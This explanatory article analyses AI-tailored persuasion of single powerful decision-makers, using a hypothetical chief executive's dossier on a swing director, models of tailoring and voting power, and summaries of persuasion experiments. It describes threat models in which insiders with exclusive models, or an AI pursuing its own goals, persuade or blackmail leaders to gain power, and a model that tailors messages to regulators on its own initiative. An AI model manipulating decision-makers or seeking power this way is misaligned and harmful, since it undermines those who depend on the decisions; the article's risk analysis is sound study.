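# AI-Tailored Persuasion of Individual Decision-Makers

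## What it means to persuade one known decision-maker with AI

AI-tailored persuasion of individual decision-makers means using AI to change what one known, powerful person believes or decides, with arguments fitted to that person's record, beliefs and character. The person may be a company director, a regulator or a legislator. Lobbyists and advocates have always addressed such people one at a time, but they could not read all of a person's published work the night before a meeting, as a language model can. No known experiment has tested this kind of persuasion on sitting officials or directors, so estimates of the danger have to rely on related evidence.

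Suppose a company's seven-member board must decide whether to buy a rival, mostly with borrowed money. Three directors favour the purchase and three oppose it. The seventh, a former auditor, is undecided. The chief executive wants the deal. He has a capable language model and the undecided director's whole public record: eleven years of speeches and committee minutes, her votes on two other boards, and a newspaper column in which she attacked takeovers funded by debt. He asks the model which case for the purchase she would take most seriously.

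The director is the *target*, the person whose belief or decision someone is trying to change. She is also the *pivotal member* of the board, because the other six are split and her vote decides the outcome. The executive's material is a *dossier*, a record of one person's statements, votes, interests, contacts and inferred traits. The inferred traits are a model's guesses and may be wrong. His attempt is an example of the *one-target case*, in which someone tries to persuade one known decision-maker rather than a large audience.

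Campaigns aimed at large audiences often rely on a *generic message*, a persuasive message written without any information about its recipient. Many also use *microtargeting*, which means sending different messages to different people based on data about them. *Personalization* is the broader term for changing a message to fit information about the individual who receives it. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an article on research by the psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, traces personalization back to Aristotle. Teeny's main point about AI is that a message that once took a seller's time and knowledge of the customer is becoming cheap to produce for anybody.

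The executive's position differs from a campaign's on five points.

| | Mass persuasion | One-target case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of targets | Thousands or millions | One |
| Information per target | A few facts, such as age, party or purchases | A dossier that may cover decades |
| Length of contact | Usually seconds or minutes | Often weeks of memos, calls and meetings |
| Chance to test messages first | Good: try several on samples, keep the best | Almost none on the target herself |
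| Consequence of one success | One more vote or sale among many | Possibly the whole decision |

Most of these favour the executive, but the chance to test messages does not, and this matters a good deal because researchers usually measure persuasion as an average. The *persuasive effect* is the average difference in opinion between people who received a persuasive message and a control group, generally in points on a 0 to 100 scale. If readers of a message about takeovers end at 54 and the control group ends at 50, the effect is 4 points. That average is enough for a campaign but not for the executive, since some people may have moved by 20 points while others stayed put or moved the wrong way. *Effect heterogeneity* is the degree to which the same message works differently on different people. When it is low, the dossier is nearly useless, because the best message for the public is also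 about the best message for her. Knowing her is more useful when heterogeneity is high, provided that the executive can judge correctly, without a test, how she will respond.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026), AI models tried to persuade some of the 14,779 participants to sign real petitions or give money to charity. Across 17,950 responses, the models had sizable effects on what people did, but those effects were not correlated with the effects on attitudes. A message that warms the director to the purchase might therefore not be the one that wins her vote. Opinion and action may be more closely linked in a boardroom than on a petition website, though, because she has to vote one way or the other, and voting yes takes no more effort than voting no.

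### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Whether the executive does anything wrong depends on how he uses the dossier. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines *persuasion* as any form of influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. One kind, rational persuasion, gives the target relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves her free to test them. Suppose the director's column objected to debt above three times annual earnings, and this purchase would leave the company's debt at twice its annual earnings. The executive opens his memo with that figure, which is correct, and attaches the accounts. Although he chose the argument for her alone, she can check every step of it.

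*Manipulation* is persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens the target's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias. The dossier shows that newspapers once mocked the director for blocking a deal that later made a competitor rich. The executive holds his memo back until the night before the vote and fills it with reminders of that episode. Every sentence in the memo may be true, but he is counting on the director to vote out of dread of a second humiliation, when the decision ought to rest on the accounts.

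Akbulut and colleagues define *deception* as a special case of manipulation in which the persuader deliberately causes false beliefs. The executive would deceive the director if he told her that the outside auditors had approved the debt forecast when they had never seen it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a July 2025 voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, defines deception without reference to intention, as model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. The difference matters if the model produces falsehoods without the executive's knowledge. He might pass on an invented precedent in good faith, and the director would be just as misled.

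*Coercion* works by forcibly restricting the target's choices, so it is not persuasion. The executive coerces the director if he warns her that her daughter's firm will lose its contract with the company unless she votes yes. He doesn't need a good argument to do this, so a model's skill with words adds little.

Fitting an argument to a listener, as barristers do for judges, is ordinary advocacy until it misleads or exploits. It is hard to say where exploitation starts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding, and acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to tell it from legitimate influence. The honest memo about debt shows why. The director knows what the executive wants and can verify his figures, but she does not know that a model went through eleven years of her words to select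 them. On a strict reading of "full awareness", that is manipulation. If the test is whether her reasoning stayed intact, it is not. This second test seems better, if only because the first would also count it as manipulation when a lobbyist researches a legislator without telling her.

Definitions made for ordinary users also fit officials badly because they judge outcomes by the target's own interests. Akbulut and colleagues separate *process harm*, which manipulation always causes because it overrides the target's deliberation, from *outcome harm*, which depends on whether the change in belief or behaviour harms the target's interests. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, likewise contrasts helping people make choices that serve their interests with tricking them into harmful ones. But a director votes on behalf of other people. If the executive manipulates her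 into approving a ruinous purchase, she may keep her seat and her fee while the shareholders and employees bear the losses. For a decision-maker, the outcome to measure is what happens to the people who depend on the decision.

### The argument for concern

The worry about the one-target case rests on four premises:

1. A few people hold the power to make decisions that affect many others.
2. AI systems persuade well.
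3. An AI system can use a great deal of information about one person.
4. Some insiders hold better models than anyone else.

An *insider* here is someone at an AI developer who can use models or computing power that outsiders cannot. The four premises are supposed to imply that an insider could change a major decision by persuading one person, with a skill that neither she nor her advisers can match.

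Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) develop the first premise in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, though their persuader is a future AI system with its own goals and with abilities far beyond a person's. Until capable robots are common, such a system would need people to act for it in the physical world. They argue that it would not need many, because in a government or corporation with a strong hierarchy it could influence just the leaders, who can influence everyone below them. Their example is a dictator whom the AI persuades to further its aims in exchange for technological or political advantages. This is closer to a bargain than to persuasion by argument, and they also mention blackmail, which is coercion. Part of their case would therefore hold even if AI argued no better than people do.

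The seven directors on the board in the example, by contrast, are equals, and the undecided one can't give orders to the others. She matters because her vote would decide the outcome, which stops being true as soon as one of the other six changes sides. The person at the top of a hierarchy has more lasting influence but is usually harder to reach. The European Commission's code evidently covers both kinds of people as well as the general public, since its list of systemic risks includes harmful manipulation that targets "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) has an entry for a model that, on its own initiative, tailors its messages to executives and regulators. Records of past attempts to influence particular officials and directors are the best evidence of whether people who want a decision changed do single out individuals.

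The evidence for the second premise is already strong, at least for members of the public. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert human persuaders on policy questions and charitable giving. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462*. The advantage was much smaller months later. That would matter to someone trying to change public opinion permanently, but the executive needs the director's agreement only until she votes.

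The third premise covers both building an accurate profile of a person and using it to make a better argument. A model could be good at one and poor at the other. Tests in which AI systems profile named people are relevant to the first ability. Experiments on the second compare tailored messages with generic ones, or compare how a persuader performs with and without information about what the target knows and wants. According to Kellogg Insight, facts such as age may be too broad to help much, while values and beliefs are more promising. A director's speeches and votes contain plenty of evidence of both values and beliefs.

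*AI-Enabled Coups*, a report that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025 through Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, states the fourth premise most fully. They observe that anyone who seizes power has so far needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse. Advanced AI could remove that check in several ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and staff with AI systems loyal to them alone, or the heads of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that others then rely on. The route that matters here is exclusive access, in which a few senior people in an AI project or a government have sole use of superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategic planning, cyber offence and persuasion, and use them to gather power step by step. The coup argument could stand without persuasion, but persuasion is the one ability on that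 list that an insider could use on a regulator or a fellow director without breaking into anything or giving an order.

A developer has every new model before its customers do, so some inequality of access is certain, though its size at a given moment is harder to determine. The forum post *the coup that arrived early* treats Anthropic's announcement of its Claude Mythos Preview model, less than a year after the Forethought report, as the moment when the warning came true. The post comments on who holds strong models, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used one to persuade an official. Insiders may have a second advantage in *post-training*, the further training that shapes a language model's behavior after its initial training on text. Outsiders mostly have to use the model as released. Comparing stronger models with weaker ones, and the same model before and after post-training for persuasion,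 can show how much these advantages matter. If a slightly older public model persuades almost as well, the fourth premise may be true but matter little.

### The argument for doubt

Sceptics can accept that AI persuades the public well and still deny that a dossier adds much. In large studies, personalization has added little on average, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that its gains were small compared with those from model scale and post-training. This finding weakens the third premise but strengthens the fourth, because insiders control both scale and post-training. One possible reason for the small gains, which the forum post *levels of superpersuasion* presents as a hunch without data, is that people may not differ enough in what moves them for true individualization to work much better than about 100 standard profiles. Whether a small average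 gain means a small gain for a single person depends on how much the effect varies between people, which is partly a question for theory.

According to the same post, much human persuasion is really exchange, and an AI system confined to a text channel has no money or status to offer. This makes some of the more extreme scenarios less plausible, but it gives the director little protection, because the executive who brings her the model's arguments can offer both.

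Decision-makers also differ from the people in most experiments. They tend to be informed, to have advisers, and to expect that whoever approaches them wants something. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* attributes the models' edge to the volume of information they deliver, and a director who has read the board papers has less left to learn. Personalization may also put her off, since Teeny warns that it can backfire when it feels invasive. Bengio and colleagues concede that trying to persuade someone who is hard to persuade can expose part of the plan. They add that a persuader could lower that risk by building trust first, or by only nudging a person who is already choosing between two actions, such as an undecided director. Field experiments on legislators and other officials are the most direct evidence of how far decision-makers' knowledge and wariness protect them,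 and tests of protective measures can show whether advisers, warnings or disclosure rules add to that protection.

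## Theory: when a small average gain can be large for one person

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, giving a model information about the user raised its persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalization added more than 1 point. This could be because people differ little in which arguments persuade them, or because they differ a lot but the models predicted poorly who would respond to which argument.

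### An illustrative model of tailoring

A simple model separates the two explanations. It is only an illustration. Its round numbers make the arithmetic easy, and nobody has estimated them for directors or officials. Suppose that the effect of a message on a person has three parts:

effect = the person's general persuadability + the message's average quality + the fit between the two

Persuadability is how far this person moves in response to messages of any kind. Quality is how well the message works on people on average. Fit is how much better or worse this message works on this person than expected from the other two. Fit averages zero across people and has a standard deviation of *t* points. If *t* is 3, the effect of a message of average quality is within 3 points of its expected effect for about two thirds of people.

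The executive has a reason to open the dossier only because of the fit term. He can learn a message's quality by testing it on the public. Knowing how persuadable people are would help a campaign decide whom to contact, but the executive has to persuade this director, and her persuadability is the same whichever memo he sends.

Now suppose he has *k* drafts that are equally good on average, each resting on a different argument. His language model reads the dossier, predicts how well each draft fits her, and he sends the one with the highest prediction. Let *r* be the correlation between predicted fit and true fit. Then:

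expected gain from tailoring = *r* × *t* × E(*k*)

E(*k*) is the expected maximum of *k* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The draft with the best prediction is, on average, E(*k*) standard deviations above the mean prediction. Because the predictions are imperfect, only a share *r* of that lead carries over to true fit, and multiplying by *t* converts the result into points. Plant breeders use the same arithmetic. *In pursuit of a better world*, a review of crop improvement, gives genetic gain as selection intensity times accuracy times the genetic standard deviation, divided by the time between generations.

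For ten drafts, E(*k*) is about 1.54. If *t* is 3 points, a persuader that reads the director poorly (*r* = 0.2) gains about 0.9 points by tailoring, and one that reads the director very well (*r* = 0.8) gains about 3.7.

| Expected gain in points, ten drafts | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| *t* = 1 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 1.23 | 1.54 |
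| *t* = 3 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 3.69 | 4.62 |

A dossier can raise *r* but not *t*, because reading about a person doesn't change how much people differ. An average gain of a little over 0.4 points could come from a population with large differences and a persuader who reads them badly (*t* = 3, *r* = 0.1), or from one with tiny differences and a persuader who reads them well (*t* = 0.35, *r* = 0.8). Better information would lift the gain to 3.7 points or more in the first population. In the second, even perfect knowledge of the director would raise it only to about half a point. After a null result from thin data, a large gain for one target therefore remains possible only if people differ enough in what persuades them. For the general public, Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, found that they differ little.

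There is at least a theoretical reason to expect some differences. Freeborn (2026), in *Change My View*, argues that two perfectly rational people can read the same evidence and end up disagreeing more, because each weighs it using background assumptions, such as which sources are reliable. If the executive circulates an investment bank's favourable forecast, a director who trusts banks becomes keener on the purchase, while one who believes that banks inflate forecasts when their fee depends on the deal may become more suspicious of it. Freeborn concludes that persuasion in such cases first requires agreement on the background assumptions. A record of speeches and votes is a reasonable place to look for those assumptions.

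The gain grows slowly with the number of drafts. E(*k*) is 0.56 for two drafts, 1.54 for ten and 2.15 for thirty-nine, so going from ten drafts to thirty-nine raises the gain by 40 percent. Quadrupling the accuracy would quadruple it. The gain also depends on the drafts differing in substance. If all ten are variations on the debt argument and their fits correlate at 0.75, the gain halves. Language models have made drafts almost free, so the main limit is now knowledge of the director.

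The formula also gives an average over many such choices, and the executive makes only one. At *r* = 0.2, the draft he picks will suit the director worse than a typical draft more than a third of the time. At *r* = 0.8, that happens about one time in twenty.

### When differences between people are worth exploiting

The ten drafts were equally good on average, which makes tailoring look better. In *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, Shchetkina and Berman (2024) drop that assumption and compare personalization with the strongest simple alternative, sending everyone the single best message. In their example, a shop texts its customers either "sale ends today" or a warning that few items are left. In one hypothetical experiment, the two texts bring average spending of 24.5 and 26.5, and giving each customer the better text for their income raises the average to 26.9. In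 another, customers' responses vary with income exactly as before, but the averages are 19.5 and 31.5, so the second text is better for practically everyone and personalization adds nothing.

For two messages and perfect predictions, they derive the gain as

gain = *s* × φ(*d*/*s*) − *d* × [1 − Φ(*d*/*s*)]

where *d* is the gap in average quality, *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between a person's responses to the two messages, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. In the model above, *s* equals *t* times the square root of 2. With *t* at 3 and no gap in quality, the gain is about 1.7 points, the same as the tailoring formula gives for two drafts and *r* = 1. A gap of 5 points cuts it to about a quarter of a point. If one argument for the purchase is simply much better than the others, the executive should send that one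 to all the directors and can leave the dossier shut.

The quantity *s* in turn depends on how much responses vary and on how strongly a person's responses to different messages correlate. When the correlation is high, customers who spend a lot after one text also spend a lot after the other. They differ more in how persuadable they are than in which text suits them, so personalizing the text gains little even if responses vary widely. Shchetkina and Berman found high correlations, 0.61 and 0.80, in two field experiments that used text messages to encourage flu vaccination.

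Those two experiments also show that richer data can make personalization more effective. One tested 22 messages on 689,693 people at Walmart, and the best of five personalization methods beat the best single message by 4 percent. The other tested 19 messages on 74,811 patients of two American health systems, and the best method beat the best single message by 18 percent, raising the vaccination rate from 31.5 to 37.3 percent. The health systems had more data on each person, including smoking status and past flu shots. When the researchers used only the variables that both datasets contained, they could no longer detect most of the differences among the patients, and the measured variation fell by two thirds, almost to the Walmart level.

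This is the best argument for taking a dossier seriously, since a study with limited data may find little variation to exploit even when there is a lot. But it doesn't apply directly to the director. A text about a flu shot prompts people to do something many of them already approve of. The health systems' extra data also came with thousands of observed responses to each message, whereas the executive has more data about one person but no observed responses.

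### What a vote adds

A small change in opinion can matter a great deal if it decides a vote. If an undecided director has the deciding vote on a purchase, raising the probability that she votes yes from 40 to 50 percent also raises the purchase's chance of approval from 40 to 50 percent.

The calculation changes when the purchase needs two more votes. Suppose that only two directors firmly support it, three oppose it and two are undecided, each with a 40 percent chance of voting yes. If the undecided directors decide independently, the purchase passes with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. Raising both directors' chances to 50 percent increases that probability to 25 percent, a gain of 9 points that requires two successful attempts at persuasion. Raising only one director's chance to 50 percent increases it to 20 percent.

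It also helps to know how the others will vote. *Voting power and Qualified Majority Voting with a "no vote" option* (2008) describes Lionel Penrose's measure of a voter's power, which is the probability that the person's vote is decisive when everyone else votes at random. On a seven-member board, a vote is decisive when the other six split three to three, which happens in 20 of 64 possible patterns, or 31 percent of the time. If an executive knew nothing about how the others would vote, making one director 10 percentage points more likely to vote yes would add only about 3 points to the chance of approval. If he knew the other six were evenly split, it would add all 10. For comparison, *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimated that the average American had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election.

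These percentages measure something different from points on an opinion scale. To convert points into percentages, suppose that the director votes yes if her support for the purchase is above 50 on the day, and that unrelated events before then will push it up or down with a standard deviation of 5 points. If her support is now 48.7, she has a 40 percent chance of voting yes. The poor reader's gain of 0.9 points raises that chance to 47 percent, and the good reader's 3.7 points raise it to 69 percent. If the standard deviation is 15 points instead, she has a 40 percent chance when her support is about 46, and a gain of 3.7 points raises that chance only to 50 percent. For a director whose support is at 20, neither gain makes any practical difference. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) shows how the two measures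 differ in real data. A conversation with a chatbot moved people by 0.363 points on a five-point index of attitudes to immigration policy, while the share who supported one of the policies in the index rose by about 13 percentage points.

The conversion can be more abrupt if the director also decides how much to read. *Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) models a sponsor who wants a committee to approve a project. Each member has an estimate of the probability that the project would benefit her, and can find out for certain by studying a report, which takes time and effort. Suppose a member gains 10 if an approved project turns out well and loses 10 if it turns out badly, and the effort of studying the report is equivalent to a loss of 2. If her probability is below 20 percent, she rejects the project without reading. Between 20 and 50 percent, she is a "mellow opponent" in the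 paper's terms, who will read the report and approve only if it shows that she benefits. Above 50 percent, she will approve without reading if nobody offers her a report.

The effect of a 10-point rise in her belief then depends on where it starts. A rise from 5 to 15 percent changes nothing, while a rise from 25 to 35 percent raises the chance that she approves by 10 points. A slightly larger rise, from 40 to just over 50 percent, takes that chance from 40 percent to certainty, because the sponsor no longer has to let her check. Real directors are less mechanical, but a little persuasion may still be enough to make someone decide without checking, a danger that average opinion scores would miss.

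Committee members also watch each other, so the assumption of independent votes may be the least realistic part of the 16 percent calculation. *Consensus building* (2007) models how a sponsor can set off a "persuasion cascade" by winning over one credible member whose approval convinces the next. In the example of the two undecided directors, each has a 40 percent belief, and we can add the assumption that there is a 30 percent chance that the purchase would benefit both. Once the first director has studied the report and approved, the second raises her own estimate to 0.3 divided by 0.4, or 75 percent, and approves without reading it. Because the executive has to persuade only the first director, the purchase passes with probability 40 percent, compared with 16 percent when the directors judge independently.

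### Strong and weak prior beliefs

How far any argument moves the director depends on how much she already knows. In Bayesian updating, the standard account of how a rational person revises a belief, one can treat prior knowledge as a number of past observations and take a weighted average:

new belief = (prior observations × old belief + new observations × new evidence) ÷ total observations

Suppose the director believes that 20 percent of debt-funded takeovers succeed, and the executive's evidence points to 70 percent and carries the weight of two observations. If her belief also rests on two observations, she moves halfway, to 45 percent. If it rests on fifty, the new evidence gets a weight of 2/52, or about 4 percent, and she moves to roughly 22 percent. The same memo therefore moves a reader with little prior evidence by 25 points and a reader with much more by about 2.

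Eleven years of speeches make the director easier to understand, but they also suggest she has thought about the subject for that long, so her views are more likely to rest on fifty observations than on two. The people a persuader can learn most about may therefore be the hardest to persuade on the subjects they are known for. But their knowledge is uneven. The director may have firm views on debt and almost none on whether this rival's customers would stay after a sale. A dossier that shows where she knows little would be more useful to a persuader than one that shows what she believes most strongly.

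The weight of the evidence depends on who presents it. Ten successful takeovers may count as only two observations to her if she knows that the executive picked them. In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, Little (2023) describes the central puzzle of persuasion as why anyone listens to a person who is known to want to change their mind. The solutions he reviews include shared interests, claims that the listener can verify, and the speaker's need to protect a reputation. All three apply to some extent in a boardroom. A weak argument can even hurt the speaker's case. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, explain that a listener who knows the speaker has an agenda expects his best evidence, so if it is weak, she infers that he has nothing better.

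It is less clear whether the executive should ask her to believe something far from her current view. In simple Bayesian updating, more extreme evidence always moves her further, but people may discount claims that conflict with their beliefs. Christensen's *Optimal Persuasion under Confirmation Bias* shows that such claims become counterproductive only when this bias is strong. A message tailored to the target's beliefs therefore need not stay close to them.

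### From receiving a message to deciding the outcome

The analysis so far has assumed that the director reads the memo. The political scientist John Zaller built a theory of public opinion around the fact that people often don't take in the messages aimed at them. In his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, a person must *receive* a message, meaning encounter and understand it, before she can *accept* or reject it. A decision-maker must then also act on what she has accepted, and her action must settle the outcome. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of these four stages, each conditional on the ones before it.

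Suppose that the chief executive has a 95 percent chance of getting the director to read his memo, that she has a 30 percent chance of accepting its argument if she reads it, and that if she accepts it she votes accordingly 90 percent of the time. Her vote is decisive, so the memo has about a 26 percent chance of winning the decision. An outside activist sends her the same memo, but her assistant screens the post, so it has only a 5 percent chance of reaching her and about a 1.4 percent chance of winning the decision. A model that doubled the chance of her accepting the argument would raise the activist's chance of winning only to 2.7 percent.

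A stronger model thus helps mostly at one of the four stages, and an insider at an AI developer who cannot reach a regulator may be less able to persuade one than a well-connected lobbyist with an ordinary chatbot. Chen and colleagues found that reception was also the main obstacle in mass persuasion. They advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people a dollar to talk to a persuasive chatbot. The advertisement was seen by 8,253 users, but in only 73 conversations did the user reply at least twice.

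Powerful people are unusual at both of Zaller's stages, receiving messages and accepting them. In the theory, as Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) summarise it, people who follow politics closely receive more messages and are also better at seeing when a message conflicts with their values, so they accept or reject it more consistently. A director would then be easy to reach but hard to persuade. *The RAS Model* tests the theory on voters in Canada's 1988 election, which centred on a free trade agreement with the United States, and the results supported only the first part. Of the most politically aware third, 65 percent knew where the parties stood, against 30 percent of the least aware third. But among people who had received the messages, the more aware were no better at matching their opinion to their values. In such a public campaign on a single issue, even inattentive voters could work out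 which side suited them. A technical question before a regulator gets less publicity, so expertise may give more protection there.

Zaller has since become more doubtful about the stage between opinion and action. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012), which looks back at his book, cites evidence that party leaders can change what their supporters say in surveys, but that the supporters give these new opinions little weight when they vote. Similarly, a legislator may find a memo convincing and still vote with her party. The director has no party whip, which is one reason to expect a higher figure at this stage for her than for a legislator.

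### One attempt and no rehearsal

The executive gets no trial run, which affects *r* more than anything else in the model. He has to rely on his own judgment or his language model's. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's impressions of how persuasive a message is rarely matched its measured effect, and even political professionals predicted effects badly. He could test his drafts on a model playing the director, but the imitation would be based on the same dossier. If the dossier is wrong about her, the rehearsal will repeat the error and make him more confident in it.

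He also gets no measured feedback afterwards. If the director thanks him for a thoughtful memo, she may be persuaded or merely polite. If she votes yes, he can't tell whether she would have done so without the memo. Weeks of meetings do give him some clues that a single message would not, such as which objections she keeps returning to. These may improve his predictions, but they can't replace a control group.

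A failed attempt can also leave him worse off than saying nothing. Suppose a successful attempt raises her chance of voting yes from 40 to 50 percent, but discovering how he used her record would anger her and lower it to 10 percent. He would gain 10 points or lose 30, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below one in four. The chance must be even lower if she would tell the other directors, since he could then lose votes he already had.

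## Experiments on AI's general persuasive power and the value of a stronger model

Tailoring can only add to what a good generic message already achieves. If the chief executive's language model writes a better case for the purchase than any person could, he may not need the dossier. If his model is also better than everyone else's, that advantage alone might decide the vote. Experiments on members of the public are relevant to both possibilities.

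### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the hardest test so far, four experiments that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran with university researchers between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The partner was an AI model or a human, assigned at random, and participants weren't told which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

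The AI models had instructions to argue with facts and evidence. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to champion debaters, and a third experiment added professional canvassers.

| Human persuaders | Background and preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Online survey workers, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
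| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Median of about 10,000 career conversations, a week to prepare | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at a major international competition, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation. The AI still moved people by about 13 points on average, compared with 8 for the debaters. It led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and the highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

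In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, open questions or the other person's values than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest, even though people might be expected to win by listening and telling stories, which a debate format doesn't reward.

### Why the AI won

The researchers first tried to close the gap by training the humans. Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, a change that could be due to chance. The AI's lead was 6.0 points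 before the coaching and 4.1 after it, with each experiment analysed separately.

Holding the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace had a much larger effect. Their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). Without those limits, the models had produced 294 words in under a second, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to type a 54-word reply.

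The slowed models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. Slowing the models changed their speed, length and number of claims at once, so it can't prove that the claims were what persuaded people, but the results together make that likely.

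Participants who received a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

There are several possible reasons why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may simply look like a strong case. A long list is also more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. If that is the reason, sending many claims can partly replace knowing the target. An AI that sends the director 37 claims would not have to work out which of them suits her, and the executive could likewise send all ten of his drafts instead of choosing one. The dossier would then help most when he has time for only one argument, such as in a two-minute conversation before the meeting.

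The same finding suggests that the AI would have less of an advantage in a boardroom. The debaters lost largely because they had to type. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and the humans couldn't start a reply until their partner had finished. A lobbyist can hand over a forty-page brief that took a month to write, and anyone talking across a table says far more than 54 words in a minute and a half. The AI's speed helps most when the target asks unexpected questions and wants detailed answers at once, or when the persuader has no staff to write the brief.

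The executive would probably send the director a memo, since she has little reason to argue with his chatbot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and one from GPT-4.5 by 6.9. Conversations with the same models were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive, so a memo is about a third less persuasive than a conversation. He might recover part of the difference by taking her objections back to the model between meetings.

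### Donations and durability

For the fourth experiment, the AISI researchers chose a task that professionals knew well. AppcoUK, a fundraising firm, had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers tried to persuade participants to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the same task, with instructions to explain what a donation achieves. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a commentary published by Forethought, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. They are even weaker evidence about a vote on a takeover, but the result shows that the AI's lead extends beyond survey answers.

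Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People from the fundraising experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. The loss was smaller over a shorter period in the *Levers* experiments, where 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

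The fading matters little to the executive, who needs the director's agreement only until the vote. But a regulator who supervises a firm for ten years makes many decisions, and a persuader would have to keep returning to her. Researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or people would tire of them.

### How far the results apply to officials

The experiments' only evidence on expertise comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, where the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Knowledge narrowed the lead by less than a quarter. But the better-informed participants were still members of the public, and a former auditor knows corporate debt far better than they knew the issues they discussed. The AI's lead would probably shrink further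 with her, and she would be more likely to notice false claims, which the participants mostly missed.

The lead varied more with starting opinions than with knowledge. It was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to the proposal and 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable, although part of this difference may be because people who already agree have less room to move.

Unlike a director, the participants had also signed up to be in a study, and they were talking to strangers. The researchers warn that the AI's lead may not hold against a persuader whom the audience already knows and trusts. This matters if the AI has to compete with the executive, but much less if it writes for him, since he can add its arguments to whatever trust he has earned. A more serious gap is that each participant heard only one side, while the director will also hear from the three colleagues who oppose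 the purchase, and they may have a model of their own.

### The value of a larger model

If public models are already this persuasive, private access to a better one matters only if it is much more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* gives the best estimate of that difference. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in experiments with 19 language models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared participants' opinions afterwards with those of a control group. The computing power used to train the models varied by a factor of more than 10,000.

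Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with an extra 1.59 points of persuasive effect. Among open models that the researchers had post-trained identically, so that they differed mainly in size, the increase was 1.83 points. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, it was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so there may have been no gain.

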